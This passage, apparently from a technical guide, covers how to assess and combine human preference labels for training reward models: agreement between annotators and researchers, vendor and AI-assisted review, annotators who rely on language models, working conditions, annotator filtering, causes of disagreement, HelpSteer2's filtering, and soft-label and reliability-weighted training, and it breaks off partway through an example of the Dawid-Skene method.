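If annotators are supposed to apply the researchers' judgement, the most direct check is to have both label the same items. Three early OpenAI projects published results from this check. The last column of the table corrects for chance agreement, which is 25% for a choice among four responses and 50% for a choice between two.

| Project | Responses to choose from | Researchers with each other | Researchers with annotators | Researchers with annotators, corrected |
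|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful story continuations | 4 | 62% | 38% or 44% | 0.17 or 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 4 | 61% | 46% or 38% | 0.28 or 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 2 | 73% | 77% | 0.54 |
| WebGPT, answers with sources | 2, with ties allowed | Not reported | 74% | About 0.48 |

The 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues gives two inconsistent sets of figures for how often the authors agreed with Scale's annotators. In the main text, the rates are 38% on story continuations and 46% on summaries. In an appendix table, they are 44% and 38%, and the 38% and 46% are instead the annotators' rates of agreement with one another. The appendix is probably right. It has a smaller margin of error for the 38% and 46%, which fits agreement among annotators because five of them labelled each shared item, whereas the authors labelled only 100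 items. In both versions, the annotators agreed with the authors much less often than the authors agreed with each other.

If the appendix is right, the annotators also agreed with one another about summaries more often (46%) than they agreed with the authors (38%). The margins of error are wide, but a shared shortcut could cause such a gap. Ziegler and colleagues report that some annotators quickly tested a summary's accuracy by checking whether it copied sentences from the original. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences, and the annotators liked the results. Measuring agreement between annotators would not have exposed this problem.

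In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues kept in much closer contact with annotators. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements in one-to-one video calls. They also had annotators write down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Agreement was much higher than in 2019, even after correcting for chance. But the team had also changed the schedule, the website and the number of responses to choose from, so closer contact may not explain the whole increase.

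Researchers' agreement with one another is a sensible benchmark for the annotators. In the 2020 project, it ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. The researchers themselves would not have met an 85% requirement on the hardest comparisons. Their agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed together, so a developer should measure agreement before any discussion.

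This check can't detect mistakes that the researchers share.

### Second review, by people and by AI

In a second review, a reviewer reads a finished label and accepts, corrects or rejects it. This can catch errors on ordinary items, such as a written reason that praises response A when the annotator chose response B. Reviewers who see the original label first may be too ready to accept it, so it is worth having them label a random sample without seeing the original labels.

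Reviewers can also be wrong. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described being marked down by a reviewer who had none, and then having to appeal. Managers instead suggested raising the average by doing more good tasks. A buyer should ask what qualifications a vendor's reviewers have, especially for specialist items.

Vendors now use language models for some of this work. Scale AI described its system, Archie, in June 2026. AI agents compare each label with the project's quality rules, and some can search the web or debate one another. Human experts handle the unusual cases. Scale tunes the agents by repeatedly adjusting their instructions and testing them against a set of ideal examples. It says it requires Archie to match expert human reviewers before using it on a project.

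Other parts of Archie estimate whether a language model wrote an annotator's text, check for behaviour that suggests low effort, and filter out nonsense. All of this comes from the vendor's own account, which doesn't cover how often Archie rejects good labels or accepts bad ones.

A particular risk with preference labels is that an AI judge will reject human choices that differ from its own, so that the buyer pays human prices for labels that mostly repeat the judge's choices. To check for this, the buyer could ask for a random sample of accepted and rejected labels and have its own researchers judge them again without seeing the verdicts.

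### Annotators who use language models or make little effort

Most evidence about annotators using language models concerns written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models, though this doesn't show what share of workers did so. Earlier work they cite estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and in another study 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one for open-ended questions. Nine respondents to the 2026 survey admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

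The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak signs of AI use. About 64% mentioned an AI-like writing style, and the same share mentioned unusually fast completion. Only five used automatic detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in this setting. About 39% had rejected submissions, and the same share had blocked workers.

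Some preference projects ask for a written reason with each label, and a developer could check these reasons for the same signs. But a polished reason is poor evidence that the choice came from a model, because an annotator with weak English may choose unaided and then use a language model to tidy up the explanation.

Writing style can't reveal whether an annotator used a language model to choose between A and B. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead test whether an annotator's choices contain information that a language model wouldn't have supplied. The developer has a language model label the same items, then groups the items by the model's label. Within each group, the developer checks whether the annotator's label for an item matches colleagues' labels for that item more often than it matches their labels for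 other items.

For example, suppose the language model chooses A on 100 items, but 20 of those A responses contain an invented reference. Two careful annotators notice this and choose B on those 20 and A on the rest, so they agree on every item. If the developer compares one person's answer to one item with the other's answer to a different item, they agree only about 68% of the time. Each scores 32 points, the difference between the two agreement rates. An annotator who copies the model chooses A every time and agrees with a careful colleague 80% of the time, whether the developer compares answers to the same item or to different items, so the copier scores zero.

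Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 preference items with four labels each, replacing some of the real annotators with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common label. A genuine annotator scored higher than a cheat in 85% of possible pairings, compared with 65–70% for older methods.

That is still too inaccurate for automatic dismissal. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that catches 77% of cheats also flags 23% of genuine annotators. In a pool of 100 with ten cheats, it would flag about eight cheats and 21 genuine annotators.

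The method works best when the developer correctly guesses which language model the cheating annotators are using. It also needs items with several labels, and it may fail on people who consult a model but sometimes overrule it. The models tested are now old. As newer models agree more closely with careful annotators, the method will have less human information to detect in the labels.

### How working conditions affect the labels

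Speed is a poor sign of cheating if the vendor forces everyone to hurry. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA (a union at Google's parent company) and TechEquity (an advocacy group) surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. About 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short for accurate work. A third skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason.

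One former Outlier worker described projects that allowed five minutes to read an essay-length response, grade it and write feedback. The average item in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has about a thousand words and takes around four minutes to read at a normal pace, so a five-minute limit would leave about one minute to check facts, choose a response and explain the choice.

Some platforms also refuse to pay for tasks that run over the limit. An annotator who notices a doubtful claim near the time limit then has a financial reason to ignore it. A developer should time its own researchers on a sample of items before setting a limit, and should allow more time for long items.

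Unclear standards cause a different problem, because annotators can't correct a mistake that nobody has explained. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, and several workers described having tasks rejected without explanation. Showing annotators their disagreements, as Stiennon and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Training was often poor or unpaid. In the survey, 36% called their training ineffective, and 46% said they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for at least several times a week. About a quarter were not paid for training, rising to 56% among independent contractors, and 53% were not paid for qualification tests. Unpaid training gives people a reason to finish quickly and may put off specialists who have better-paid alternatives.

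The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Many did jobs other than preference labelling, and nobody measured the quality of their labels. But the complaints resemble those in Dzieza's reporting on Mercor. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, a separate study, found similar uncertainty in 137 interviews with data workers in Europe, who depended on algorithms to assign their tasks and often didn't know how the algorithms worked.

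A developer could test the effect of time limits by randomly giving half of its annotators twice as long on the same items, then comparing the two groups' accuracy on difficult gold questions.

### Removing annotators without removing a minority view

Vendors often remove annotators who rarely agree with their colleagues. This is risky when annotators sincerely disagree. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer brief replies to requests for personal advice, while 20 prefer thorough ones. Everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time.

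Members of the majority agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 69% of the time, and members of the minority 30% of the time. Someone who picks at random agrees 50% of the time, so an agreement score makes this person look more reliable than 20 careful annotators.

If the vendor removes the 20 people with the lowest scores, the pool's agreement rate rises from 61% to 82%, but the share of labels favouring thorough replies falls from 26% to 10%. As with NVIDIA's filtered data, the higher rate covers only the labels that remain. In the data behind *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement was linked to one annotator who had left most items unlabelled, so it is worth checking for missing labels before blaming anyone's judgement.

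Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested filters on two real datasets whose creators had already identified spammers from evidence such as attention checks. The spammers were 19 of the 123 annotators in DICES-350, a set of safety judgements, and 40 of the 207 in a survey of crowdworkers. Fleisig and colleagues removed the annotators that each filter ranked lowest and compared the remaining labels with those of the genuine annotators.

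The filters worked best on the safety judgements when they removed only the lowest 2–4% of annotators. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Once a filter removed more than about 5%, the average label tended to move away from the genuine annotators' average.

Most spammers gave answers that looked much like everyone else's. The ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which can produce fairly high agreement if that answer is common. In preference items, shuffling the order of the two responses makes these spammers easier to catch.

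Removing annotators may not improve the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out those with lower agreement did not help, although they had already screened their pool and dismissed the worst performers.

A developer can tell a minority view from careless work by combining several checks. The table shows the likely results when annotators choose between two options shown in shuffled order.

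| Annotator | Clear gold questions | Agreement with colleagues | Same item again, in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | About half right | Near 50% with everyone | Changes about half the time |
| Always picks the left | About half right | Near 50% with everyone | Always changes to the other response |
| Copies a language model | Mostly right | Often high | Usually picks the same response |
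| Holds a minority view | Mostly right | High with some people, low with others | Usually picks the same response |

In the example about personal advice, two members of the minority would agree 82% of the time, but a developer can see this only if enough minority members label the same items. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model for detecting systematic differences between groups of annotators while allowing for spam. In simulations, the model recovered most of the minority's true labels even though the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. It was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, partly because some items had too few minority labels.

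Annotators who consistently disagree with the majority can still be wrong. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that only some disagreement comes from people who are better informed or have a stake in the question. If the labels concern facts, the developer should check who is right before keeping the minority's labels.

A project can reasonably require annotators to fail two different kinds of check before it removes them, such as missing gold questions and having implausibly short reading times. They should also get a chance to explain. In the American survey, 31% of respondents said a company had suspended them, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker, who suspected that an automatic flag had caused the suspension, waited three months before a manager reversed it.

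Whoever makes the decision should record the evidence. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale left spreadsheets publicly accessible that listed contractors' email addresses beside verdicts such as "low quality" and "cheating". Such brief verdicts don't help a buyer decide whether to discard someone's earlier labels, so the record should list the failed items, with the times and the annotator's explanation.

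## Finding out why annotators disagree and handling disputed items

When two careful annotators choose different responses to the same prompt, one may have missed a mistake, they may have had no firm preference and could choose differently tomorrow, or they may want different things from a chatbot. It makes sense to find the cause before deciding what to do with the item, so that the developer can avoid training on mistakes without deleting opinions it paid to collect.

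### What annotators disagree about

Much of the public evidence comes from MultiPref, the Allen Institute for AI's dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers labelled each of 10,461 response pairs. Each annotator chose a response or a tie and marked any preference as slight or clear. They also compared the responses separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *Whose Gold?* reports that annotators agreed within both groups on only 27.6% of the items.

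Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the pairs were chosen. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), MultiPref's creators paired six models in all 21 combinations, about 500 times each. Six of those combinations pair a model with itself, so more than a quarter of the pairs contain two answers from the same model, which are often close in quality.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. They called an item diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers counted the higher-scoring response as preferred. By this definition, 39% of items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

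An item with more annotators has more chances of a dissenting label, so the two percentages don't show that MultiPref's annotators were more divided. If each annotator independently had an 80% chance of choosing the same one of two responses, 48% of items would be split with three annotators and 59% with four.

Three of the researchers then sorted 50 diverging items from each dataset by cause. An item could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

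| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answers of 356 and 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for comparing two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | A request to act as a database server, answered with a description or an imitation command line | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
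| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of ability | Attempting a garbled sum or declining to | 4% | 4% |
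| Errors | Invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Safety and competing refusals contribute to disagreement in MultiPref but not in HelpSteer2, probably because of the prompts. MultiPref took some of its prompts from Anthropic's early data on harmful requests, while NVIDIA told its HelpSteer2 annotators to flag unsafe content.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not mistakes. The table supports this less firmly than it might seem to. With 50 items, a share of 38% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, counting only identical lists of causes as a match). They did not sort a comparison group of items on which annotators had agreed. Responses in those items often differ in length too, so a length difference in a disputed item may not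 be what divided annotators.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) predicts each annotator's overall choice from MultiPref's separate comparisons on each criterion. Its rule picks a response if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted the annotator's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when it used that annotator's own comparisons, and in 28.8% of the same cases when it used the average of colleagues' comparisons. The gap was similar when it used a single colleague's comparisons.

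This suggests that annotators who disagree about which response is better often disagree about which is more helpful or truthful, and not only about which quality matters more. However, the rule doesn't produce a winner when the criteria conflict, so the test leaves out the cases where priorities would matter most. Annotators may also choose a favourite first and then mark the criteria to match.

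### Labels that may not express a settled preference

Neither analysis can tell whether the same annotator would give the same label again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check this before they decide how to combine labels. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues divide labels into four types, with examples from people who scored the same response more than once for PRISM:

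- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to enter something. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A participant gave a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
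- A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention. A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 from the same person.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled. A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85.

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person's scores for identical responses differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

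Their estimates of the rate of inconsistency are less useful. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs of similar ratings in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent. But 70 of those 136 had the same prompt with different responses, which may have deserved different scores. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 55% were inconsistent.

The paper's other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. It includes three pairs of prompts that one of the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

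To compare annotators across PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues calculate an inconsistency ratio for each person on each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the person's scores

Each random group contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio far below 1 means the annotator gives similar scores to prompts on the theme, and a ratio near 1 means their scores vary about as much within the theme as across random prompts.

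Suppose an annotator scores five privacy prompts 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The variance is 50, and if random groups of this person's scores have an average variance of 500, the ratio of the two is 0.1. A second annotator scores the same prompts 10, 20, 80, 90 and 100, a variance of 1,400. If random groups of this annotator's scores have an average variance of 1,000, the ratio is 1.4. The second annotator may be unstable, or may have noticed that two of the prompts only asked how to protect one's own data. The ratio can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't use repeated items.

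This ambiguity affects the paper's most striking result. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio and simulated five-annotator votes on whether each prompt was harmful. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm on average, so a developer that filtered its pool this way would get stricter labels without intending to.

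The size of the effect is uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues report in an appendix that 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some close votes, and they give no figure for that. They say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

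The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is easier to interpret because its ten participants judged identical pairs twice. They preferred the same response both times for 68.0% of the 75 pairs, counting a switch to a tie as a change, with a margin of error of at least 11 points. The researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical responses don't fully explain the instability.

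If each person has a usual choice and makes it with the same probability each time, 68% self-agreement means they make that choice 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with identical tastes would then disagree on 32% of items. OpenAI's screened annotators for InstructGPT disagreed on about 27%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but much of the disagreement in a preference project could come from annotators' own inconsistency.

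### Telling error, instability and real difference apart

The developer can repeat items to find out whether annotators disagree because their individual judgements are unstable or because their views consistently differ. The same annotators label a random sample of items again several days later, with the responses in the opposite order. The developer then compares how often annotators match their own earlier labels with how often they agree with one another. The table shows three invented cases.

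| How annotators choose | Agreement with themselves | Agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone chooses A 80% of the time | 68% | 68% |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, and half choose B 90% of the time | 82% | 50% |

In the first two rows, annotators disagree with one another only as much as they disagree with themselves, so they have no stable differences. In the third row, the annotators split into two camps. For any item, the gap between how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with one another is twice the variance, across annotators, of the probability of choosing A. In the third row, the variance is 0.16, so the gap is 0.32, or 32 percentage points.

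The sample should be random, because disputed items contain more slips than usual. It also has to be large, since a margin of error of 4 points for the whole pool requires about 500 repeated labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, in a different session or with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the labels adds $250 to a $5,000 order. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but even with 20, the margin of error for one person's rate is about 20 points, so it could identify only the least consistent people.

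This test doesn't catch mistakes that an annotator repeats. An annotator who never checks references, for example, will choose the response with the invented reference both times. Someone with the right expertise has to check the disputed facts to find such errors. The developer can then show the evidence to the annotators, without saying which response the expert prefers, and ask them to choose again. If the people who chose the faulty response switch, they had missed the error. If they knew about the error and still prefer that response for its clarity, the dispute is about priorities.

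A stable difference can also come from the wording of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and that both may be consistent. The developer could ask both annotators which response is more informative and which is more supportive. If they agree on those questions but not on which response is more helpful, they are probably using different definitions. If they still disagree after the developer has defined "helpful" and they have understood the definition, they more likely differ in judgement or taste.

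### Choosing a procedure

The table matches each likely cause with a procedure.

| Likely cause | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Occasional independent slips | Add annotators |
| A checkable error that some annotators missed | Adjudicate |
| Different readings of the instructions | Rewrite the guideline and label the items again |
| Different users need different answers | Split the item by audience |
| Nobody has a settled preference | Drop the item or record a tie |
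| Stable differences in taste or values | Keep every label |

How to handle a disputed item can depend on what the labels are for. A developer may settle a question of taste by adding a rule if annotators are standing in for its staff, but not if the labels are supposed to record public opinion.

Adding annotators can correct independent slips, but on a question of taste it only gives a better estimate of how people are split.

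In adjudication, a qualified person examines a disputed item and decides which label to use. Adjudication suits disputes about errors of fact or the developer's policy. The adjudicator should first choose a response without seeing the labels, then read the annotators' reasons, check any claims they make, and record the decision and the evidence for it. The adjudicator should also be able to mark an item "unresolved". The original labels should stay in the data so that someone can check the adjudicator's decisions later.

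It is better to ask annotators for a one-sentence reason first, and send an adjudicator only the disputed items where someone mentions a checkable mistake or a policy question. In a project of 10,000 items with HelpSteer2's rates, annotators' preferences would diverge on about 2,400 items, and errors would contribute to about 580 of those. On many of the other 1,800, an adjudicator would only replace the annotators' taste with their own.

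Rewriting the guideline helps when it lists several qualities without saying what to do when they conflict. Pan and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. Response A offers walking and the bus and mentions the cost. Response B recommends one option in a few words. The guideline has four criteria, and each response meets two of them:

| Criterion | Winner | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
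|---|---|---|---|
| Names two options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first set of weights and loses by the same margin with the second. If the guideline permits both, two annotators can follow it exactly and still disagree. Pan and colleagues propose treating a winner as supported by the guideline only if it wins under every set of weights the guideline permits. A developer could apply this test to a sample of disputed items and add a priority to the guideline wherever permitted weights produce different winners.

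Stating priorities in advance may settle few additional disputes. In HUMAINE, another dataset with human scores for each criterion, specifying some trade-offs beforehand increased the share of pairs that Pan and colleagues' method could decide by only 2.5 percentage points. The method's results contradicted people's overall choices on 3.9% of those extra pairs, compared with 0.9% of pairs where one response was at least as good on every criterion. Annotators also seem to disagree about the criteria themselves, so a revised guideline needs worked examples of what counts as more helpful or more truthful. NVIDIA's clarifications for HelpSteer2 explained, among other things, how to judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions were unclear. After revising the guideline, the developer should have annotators label new items as well as the old ones, since they may remember how disputes over the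 old items were resolved.

Splitting an item by audience means stating in each version who is asking. A request to explain Schrödinger's cat could become two items, one from a 12-year-old and one from a physics student, each with its own labels. If agreement rises on both versions, the missing audience probably caused the disagreement. If it doesn't, the developer has paid for extra labels but has ruled out one explanation.

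Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give an example from Malaysia. A chatbot asked when the country became independent could answer 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. For each of the study's 107 prompts, three of its 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three responses was acceptable. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Making participants choose a single best response would have hidden this.

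The study doesn't show, however, that different groups of Malaysians wanted different answers. Participants accepted 65% of the responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more acceptable responses. The simplest explanation is that people often find several answers good enough. Before splitting a disputed item, a developer should ask whether each response is acceptable. If most annotators accept both, recording a tie describes their judgement better than splitting the item.

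Dropping disputed items changes the prompt distribution. Suppose a dataset has 100 safety items and 900 others, and annotators dispute 60 of the safety items and 180 of the others. Dropping all the disputed items cuts safety's share of the data from 10% to about 5%. The remaining safety items are also the easy ones, so the reward model gets no training on the cases that most need a decision. A company with a policy on refusals would do better to adjudicate the disputed safety items.

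The case for dropping disputed items is stronger for tests of general ability. Zhang and colleagues examined WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' requests. They identified its 50 most divisive prompts using a reward model that predicts how widely annotators' scores would vary. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. On six others, one model asked the user for clarification, and that response lost five times. Models that follow a cautious policy therefore lose points on questions people disagree about. Those prompts could go into a separate test of whether the model follows the company's policy.

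Keeping every label costs little once the developer has paid for the labelling, and it lets the developer use any other procedure later. The developer can store the individual labels alongside a soft label, such as 60% for A. Keeping the labels doesn't solve the problem of training, since Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favour one response almost as strongly on disputed items as on items where people agree.

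### HelpSteer2's rule on invented scores

NVIDIA combined several of these procedures for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues describe a rule for the helpfulness scores, which the published data records from 0 to 4:

1. Three annotators score both responses.
2. If their helpfulness scores differ by more than 2, two more annotators score the item.
3. NVIDIA keeps the three annotators' scores that are closest together.
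4. It drops the item if the remaining scores for either response still differ by more than 2.

NVIDIA then averages the kept scores and rounds the result. Here is how the rule would treat four invented responses:

| Response | First three scores | Added scores | Scores kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 | None | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| C | 0, 4, 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
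| D | 0, 1, 4 | 4, plus one the vendor rejects | 1, 4, 4 | Dropped |

The rule works well for response B if the score of 1 was a slip. Its result for response C is more worrying. Two of the five annotators, both among the first three, gave C full marks, but the kept scores make it look almost unanimously bad. If annotators were divided because the response was long, for example, the final data would not show that division.

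When a response has five usable scores on this scale, the closest three are always within 2 points of each other. The lowest and highest scores are at most 4 points apart, so the middle score must be within 2 points of at least one of them. The items that NVIDIA dropped probably had fewer usable scores, as with response D, or had three annotators who agreed about one response but not the other.

On average, 3.41 annotators scored each item, which suggests that about a fifth of the items needed the two extra people. The final step removed about 10% of the items, but NVIDIA and its vendor excluded about half of all labels over the whole project. Keeping three labels for each remaining item would exclude only about 21% of the labels, so much of the loss must have come from other checks. The vendor had at least two people review every label and removed work by annotators it considered untrustworthy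 or who consistently disagreed with others. If NVIDIA paid for the excluded labels too, each item in the final dataset cost about as much as six labels, though only three were kept.

Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after these improvements, and to 0.791 after the last step. NVIDIA clarified the guideline and kept the closest scores in the same period as the vendor removed annotators, so any of these changes could have contributed to the first increase. The clearer guideline may have helped annotators actually agree more. The second increase came entirely from dropping items, since no annotator changed a score.

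### Why agreement after filtering says little

If five people choose between A and B by tossing a coin, at least three of them will always match, so a developer that keeps the three closest labels will report 100% agreement on every item. The same effect raises HelpSteer2's kappa by an unknown amount, although most of its items had only three annotators.

To see how far annotators had disagreed, Zhang and colleagues restored the labels and items that NVIDIA had left out of the published HelpSteer2 data. They report a weighted kappa of 0.389. Comparing this with NVIDIA's 0.791 does not show that filtering doubled the agreement, because NVIDIA compared annotators' helpfulness scores for a single response, while Zhang and colleagues first turned each annotator's scores for two responses into a preference and reported kappa for the dataset in that form.

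If one annotator rates two responses 4 and 3 and another rates them 3 and 4, their ratings differ by only one point on each response, but they prefer different responses. The kappa for preferences could therefore be lower even without any filtering.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer comparison. For the same project, NVIDIA had also asked annotators to compare the two responses directly on the six-point scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The table compares the figures.

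| Labels compared | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores for one response | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Preferences worked out from two scores | 0.389 | Not reported |
| Direct preferences | 0.489 | 0.878 |

NVIDIA filtered the direct preferences in two stages. It first kept the three closest labels for each item and dropped the 10% of items on which those labels still differed by more than 2. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which are 4 apart, so NVIDIA would drop the item. This stage raised kappa to 0.843. NVIDIA then removed the 22% of samples whose average label rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. This stage would remove an item with labels of −1, −1 and 1, although two of the three annotators preferred the same response.

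The 0.489 figure is a better guide to how often two of these annotators would agree on a new item. It is also closer to the 0.268 that Zhang and colleagues report for MultiPref, which used different annotators, prompts and response pairs. Because 0.489 and 0.878 describe the same group of annotators, a buyer comparing vendors should ask each one for agreement on the first labels for a random sample of items, before any filtering.

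## Training on labels that conflict

When an item has several labels, the developer has to convert them into a form that a reward model can learn from. Suppose four annotators compare two responses on the six-point scale. One marks A much better, two mark A slightly better and one marks B slightly better. If marks for A count as positive, the labels are 3, 1, 1 and −1. The table shows what the reward model would be trained on under each method.

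| Method | Training signal |
|---|---|
| Majority label | A is preferred |
| Rounded average | A is slightly better (the average is 1) |
| Every label as its own example | Three examples that prefer A and one that prefers B |
| Soft label | 75% of annotators prefer A |
| Reliability-weighted vote | A is the right answer with probability 94%, if each annotator is right 80% of the time |
| Distribution of rewards | A range of scores for each response instead of a single score |

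The majority label omits the dissenting vote. The rounded average keeps some information about preference strength, but it would also be 1 if all four annotators had marked A slightly better.

The 75% soft label estimates the share of people who prefer A. The reliability-weighted vote assumes that one response is correct and estimates a 94% chance that it is A. If annotators are right 80% of the time, each vote for A multiplies the odds by four and each vote against divides them by four, so three votes to one give odds of 16 to 1.

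### What a soft label teaches the reward model

With a soft label q, the Bradley-Terry loss penalises the reward model for both possible answers, in proportion to the votes:

loss = −q × log(sigmoid(d)) − (1 − q) × log(1 − sigmoid(d)), where d = r_A − r_B

The slope of this loss is sigmoid(d) − q. If the predicted probability is below q, the slope is negative and training widens the gap between the scores. If it is above q, training narrows the gap. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) = q, which means:

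d = log(q / (1 − q))

For a 3-to-1 vote, q is 0.75 and the best gap is log 3, or about 1.10. For an even split it is zero.

A majority label sets q to 1. The slope of the loss is then sigmoid(d) − 1, which is always negative, so widening the gap d always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.29 at a gap of 1.10 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero. In practice the gap stays finite because training stops and because similar items with opposite labels pull the scores back together.

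Training on every label separately leads to the same optimum as training on a soft label. If three annotators choose A and one chooses B, the four separate losses add up to exactly four times the soft-label loss. However, items with more labels get more weight. Under a rule like HelpSteer2's, which sends disputed items to extra annotators, those items would get up to five thirds of the normal weight unless the developer divided each item's loss by its number of labels.

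A soft label from four people is also only a rough estimate, and when the vote is unanimous, no finite gap is optimal either. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote to each side. A 4-to-0 vote becomes 5 to 1, with an optimal gap of 1.61, and a 3-to-1 vote becomes 4 to 2, with an optimal gap of 0.69.

Another remedy is to change the training objective. Liu and colleagues describe a framework by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues (2024) in which the developer chooses how to convert a preference probability, q, into a reward. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, choosing log(q / (1 − q)) gives the same result as standard RLHF or DPO. Using q itself would make a unanimous vote worth 1 and an even split worth 0.5, so no vote could lead to an unlimited reward.

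### Weighting votes by reliability

Dawid and Skene published the best-known method for reliability-weighted voting in 1979. It assumes that each item has one right answer, which nobody has observed. It alternates between estimating those answers and estimating how accurate each annotator is.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label the same 100 items, with the responses shuffled. All three agree on 50 items. Ana is outvoted on 10, Ben on 20 and Chloe on 20. One round works like this:

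1. Take the majority labels as provisional answers.
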